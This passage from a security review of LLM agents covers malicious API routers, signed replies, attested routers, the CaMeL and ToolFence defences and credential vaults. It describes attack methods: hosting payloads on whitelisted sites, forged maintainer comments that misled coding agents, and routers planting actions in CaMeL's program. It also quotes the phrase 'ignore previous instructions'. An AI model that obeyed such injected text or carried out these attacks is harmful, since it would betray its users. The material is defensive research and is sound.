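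Despite the gate's perfect score, an attacker who knows about it can get past it by hosting the malicious code on a permitted site, or by placing a script on the machine first and running it later with an innocent-looking command. In a simple test, these methods worked every time. The researchers also generated all the test data with their own scripts, so none of these rates comes from real traffic.

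Fu and colleagues tested a similar whitelist of domains and packages, and it blocked only 30.8% to 44.1% of malicious calls. Much of the difference probably comes from the attacks used in each test. The gate was tested only on the two kinds of attack it was built to stop, while Fu and colleagues' 400 malicious calls include planted bugs and altered files, many of which have no domain or package name to check.

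They also had four language models review calls before execution, and sent requests to these models directly so that the router could not interfere. The ranges below cover the four levels of tampering described earlier.

| Check | Malicious calls blocked | Harmless calls as a share of all blocked calls |
|---|---|---|
| Whitelist | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.8–64.4% | 21.1–25.9% |
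| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1–62.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 40.3–49.9% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8–64.0% | 14.9–20.4% |

Qwen3.6-Plus was the best reviewer at the three subtler levels, but it still let through almost half of the malicious calls there. Some of the misses were due to the review step itself, which never examined calls that edit existing files. Those calls made up 49 of the 400 attacks, so no reviewer could have blocked more than about 88%.

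### Why most alarms are false

The figures in the last column of the table would be worse in practice, because every run contained a malicious call and real attacks are presumably much rarer. Suppose a developer screens a million calls, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. At the 89% detection rate and 6.7% false positive rate that Liu and colleagues measured, the developer would catch about 89 of the 100 malicious calls and wrongly flag about 67,000 harmless ones.

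| | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 89 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 66,993 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 67,082 |

About 0.13% of the alarms (89 of 67,082) are real. A reviewer would have to check roughly 750 alarms to find one attack, and would probably stop reading carefully long before that.

Even if the screen caught all 100 attacks, the share of its alarms that are real would rise only to 0.15%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 6.7% to about 0.009%. The policy gate does better, with about 1% of its alarms real. Its false alarms are also easier to eliminate, because adding a mirror site to the list stops all later alarms about that site.

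The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. If a router tampered with one call in 100, about 12% of the alarms would be real. Screening is therefore more useful for investigating a router the developer already suspects than for watching all traffic.

### Signed replies

A provider can digitally sign its reply with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check, without guesswork, that the signed content has not changed. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls.

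Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, built a signing system called sign-c. It works as follows:

1. A gateway next to the model extracts the parts of the reply that determine what the agent will do, namely the tool calls in order and the reason the reply ended.
2. The gateway converts them to a standard form and signs a short record of them.
3. The router forwards the reply, which it can still read and reformat.
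4. A small program on the user's machine, called a shim, rebuilds the record from the reply it received. If the record does not match the signature, the shim discards the reply before the agent sees it.

The signed record is:

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here s is the session, t the turn, q the request and c the part of the reply that the agent executes. κ puts text into the standard form, and the hash H turns it into a short fingerprint. Including the session, turn and request prevents the router from reusing an old signed reply.

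The standard form is necessary because honest routers reorder fields and change spacing, which would break a signature over the exact text. A draft proposal published through the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, would sign the exact bytes of each response, so it seems to suit only routers that pass replies on unchanged. But it includes a useful defence against routers that remove the signature. The provider publishes a notice under its internet domain saying whether it signs every response, which makes a missing signature suspicious. The sign-c shim stores the provider's key and signing policy in advance for the same reason.

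In Luo and colleagues' tests, sign-c rejected every altered reply. In one of these replies, a router had changed a single function name in a website's code, which stopped the site from neutralising hostile text from visitors. The code still passed all its public tests, so a developer would have had little reason to notice the change. Signing and encryption together added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to replies that took a median of 17.8 seconds.

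The shim also accepted all 694 honest replies in one test. Its actual false-rejection rate could still be as high as 0.4%, which would produce far more false alarms than correct ones if attacks were as rare as 1 in 10,000. A more practical concern is that the test covered reordered fields and changed spacing but not translation between providers' formats, which many routers perform.

A signature over the tool calls does not cover the model's written explanation or stop a router from copying secrets in the request. The optional encryption in sign-c hides message contents from the router. The user has to get the shim from someone other than the router's operator, who could otherwise supply a false key. The main obstacle is that model providers would have to take part. In the experiment, the researchers ran the signing gateway themselves.

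### Routers in attested hardware

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a router called AEGIS that needs no help from the provider. It handles prompts and replies inside an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's operator. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the exact program in the enclave.

A small program on the user's machine checks this statement before sending anything. If the enclave is running the expected code, the program opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The code forwards each request to one of a fixed set of addresses and returns the reply, changing neither. The operator still chooses accounts and handles billing, but never sees the text.

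Xie and colleagues tried the four router attacks that Liu and colleagues had defined. Each worked on an ordinary router, but AEGIS blocked them all. For small requests, AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds, including 2.0 from the enclave. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a four-megabyte one, which might matter for images but not for most text.

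Attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is trustworthy, so someone has to read it. The part that handles users' text was kept to 851 lines to make this feasible. When the researchers planted ten violations of its security rules, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Users also have to trust the hardware maker, the authorities that certify websites' identities, and the model provider.

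AEGIS does not disguise the size and timing of messages, so the operator can still see them. Someone who can measure each piece of a streamed reply may be able to reconstruct some of its text.

Providers would have to implement signing, and router operators would have to install AEGIS, which a dishonest operator has no reason to do. However, customers could refuse to use routers without attestation. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* makes a similar point about incentives and proposes adding protections in stages that each bring an immediate benefit. AEGIS also does not convert between providers' formats, so customers would lose one reason for using a router.

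### When authentic data is false

Signing and attestation prove where a reply came from, but not that it is true. *AEX* (2026), another proposal for signing model responses, states that its signatures do not prove factual truth. They also do not prove which version of a model produced the reply.

Checking a second source can help catch false data if the two sources fail independently. If two weather services each have a 1% chance of returning a false forecast and their failures are independent, both will be false only 0.01% of the time, and even then their forecasts will often disagree. If both resell the same forecast, the chance that both are false remains 1%, and comparing them doesn't help. Tao and Yin's agents had this problem when they ran new checks with a tool that kept returning false data.

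Untampered forecasts also differ by a degree or two, so the application has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide a small change among them. When two sources do conflict, the application can detect that something is wrong but not which source is wrong. Often there is no second source, as with the contents of a user's mailbox.

Some false data imitates the structure of a tool's response. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack on coding agents whose users had told them to follow only advice from a project's maintainer. An outsider posted a comment containing text formatted to look like a second comment under the maintainer's name. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI treated the advice as the maintainer's.

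Filters that look for instructions such as "ignore previous instructions" don't help against this attack, because the text contains none. Checking whether the action fits the user's request doesn't help either, because the action does fit. Labelling items with random codes that the attacker could not predict did work. ChatGPT Atlas did this with the buttons on web pages and resisted a version of the attack that fooled three other web agents. For the forged maintainer's comment, ordinary code could read the author field directly, since the forgery misleads only the model.

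### Limiting what a request can do

If false data or an injected instruction misleads the model, the application can still block the resulting request. The easiest protection is a narrow OAuth scope, which the service enforces whatever the model does. For example, an assistant that only looks for free time on a calendar does not need permission to send mail.

Scopes are usually coarse, however. Permission to send email normally covers every recipient, so it does little to stop an attacker who has changed only the address. Asking the user to confirm such actions helps only if the request is clear. In the attacks with forged data, Claude in Chrome asked users to approve a click without saying what it would click on. The coding agents showed the command, but with an explanation based on the forged comment.

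Users also tire of permission requests, and *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) notes that they accept the vast majority of them. It is therefore better to ask only about serious actions, such as payments and deletions, and to have ordinary code display the exact recipient and amount.

An application can also limit outbound requests by blocking internal addresses and allowing each tool to contact only the services it needs. It has to apply these limits again after every redirect, or an attacker can get around them as Krut did with ChatGPT's Actions. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that such policies miss malicious tools that stay within their permissions. The postmark-mcp server, for example, sent its hidden copies through the email service it was supposed to use.

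### Tracking where data came from

More ambitious designs follow each piece of data through the task. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Suppose a user asks the email assistant to send last month's invoice to the accountant:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to find the invoice, look up the accountant's address and send the message.
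2. A second model reads the emails and extracts the details the program needs. It cannot call tools, so an instruction in an email cannot make it send anything.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. It could refuse to send the invoice to an address that came from a stranger's email.

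This approach resembles Hardy's capabilities, because the authority comes from the user's request. Like the strict privilege rule discussed earlier, it can block tasks that depend on outside text. Li, Cao and Xiao describe a website that emails the user a login code and tells the agent to enter it. An agent that ignored every outside instruction could not log in.

The latest results come from new test cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026). With no defence, 17.5% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5%, but its utility, a measure of how well the agent did its tasks, was only 27.5%. PromptArmor, which filters text before the agent reads it, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and kept utility at 90%. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that there were only 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped just two more attacks than PromptArmor. For most users, that would not justify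 the much lower utility.

Part of the lost usefulness may come from poor documentation. CaMeL's first model has to write its program before receiving any results, so it needs information about each tool's output format, which many tool descriptions omit. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that adding this information was necessary for reasonable performance. It has to be added only once for each set of tools.

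ToolFence is designed to preserve the agent's normal workflow. One model reads only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions, then lists the permitted tools and where each argument may come from. Ordinary code checks every call against the list. If a payment should go to the recipient named in a particular bill, the code refuses an account number from anywhere else, even if the tool and the amount are correct. When the list omits a step the task needs, a separate model decides whether to add it.

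On the widely used AgentDojo benchmark, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero with Qwen3-max, while the agent's task completion rate without attacks fell by 2.0 percentage points. On a subset of tasks, agents took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence and 12.95 times as long with CaMeL. These results come from ToolFence's designers.

Tests by others have been less encouraging for this kind of defence. *INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's privileges, and a simplified version of CaMeL that checks commands. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut utility by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The full CaMeL might have done better. In the same benchmark, training the model to resist injection brought a measurable improvement.

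A single attack success rate can also make a defence look more effective than it is. In the older cases that *The Devil is in the Context* selected from existing benchmarks, no attack succeeded in any configuration, because the underlying model was recent. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) therefore records the traffic between agent and model, and counts attacks that the model refused separately from those that the surrounding software blocked. A developer needs these separate counts before switching to a cheaper model, which may refuse fewer attacks.

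All these designs assume that the model's reply is authentic. Luo and colleagues tested CaMeL against a malicious router, and 14.5% of attacks initially succeeded. The rate rose to 50.1% when the router put its malicious action inside the program that CaMeL was about to run. CaMeL's strict authorisation check relies on that program, so the check is of limited use if an attacker can write the program.

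### Making stolen credentials less useful

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault that never gives API keys to the model, so the model cannot reveal them. The agent names the service to call, and software outside its reach adds the key to the request. The vault sends each key only to the address registered for it, a safeguard that LiteLLM lacked.

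The vault passed all 16 checks that the researchers made in September 2026. The agent's code could use GitHub but found no key in its settings, its files or its copy of the request. Three websites that send back whatever they receive returned no key, and the code could not reach the internal addresses that give out cloud credentials. One connection, to an economic data service, failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request. The error exposed nothing, but it shows that a vault still needs correct settings for every service.

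Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and 16 checks are too few to estimate how often it might fail. They did not test redirects or an attacker who had taken over a permitted service. They also scored eight threats from 1 to 25 before and after adding the vault. The scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is sensible:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
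|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Agent finds a key in its surroundings | 20 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through outside text | 25 | 12 |
| Thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Connection has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |

A vault helps least with excessive permissions, because an agent that can delete a repository can still delete it without seeing the key. At METR, a vault could have kept the agent from disclosing its key, but the attacker could still have used the agent. A vault is also an attractive target because it stores many keys together, as the theft from Comet showed.

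Short-lived keys limit the damage when a key leaks. The thief in the Mexican case spent about $1,700 an hour, so a key that expired after an hour would have limited the loss to about that much. A thief could still use the key within that hour, given how quickly thieves in the decoy studies tried stolen keys. Expiry also helps little if the thief has a refresh token or still has access to the machine that receives each new key, or if the service does not enforce the expiry.

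A spending cap works even if nobody notices the theft. With both protections, the most a thief can spend is roughly:

maximum loss = the smaller of (spending cap) and (spending per hour × hours until the key expires)

A $500 cap could have limited the Mexican developers' loss to about $500 instead of $82,000, if Google had counted the charges quickly enough and refused further requests. A warning email alone would not have guaranteed that limit. The cap has to be high enough for busy days, and a thief who reaches it also locks out the owner. Giving each application its own key and cap would keep one theft from stopping the others, though a thief could still copy data quickly.
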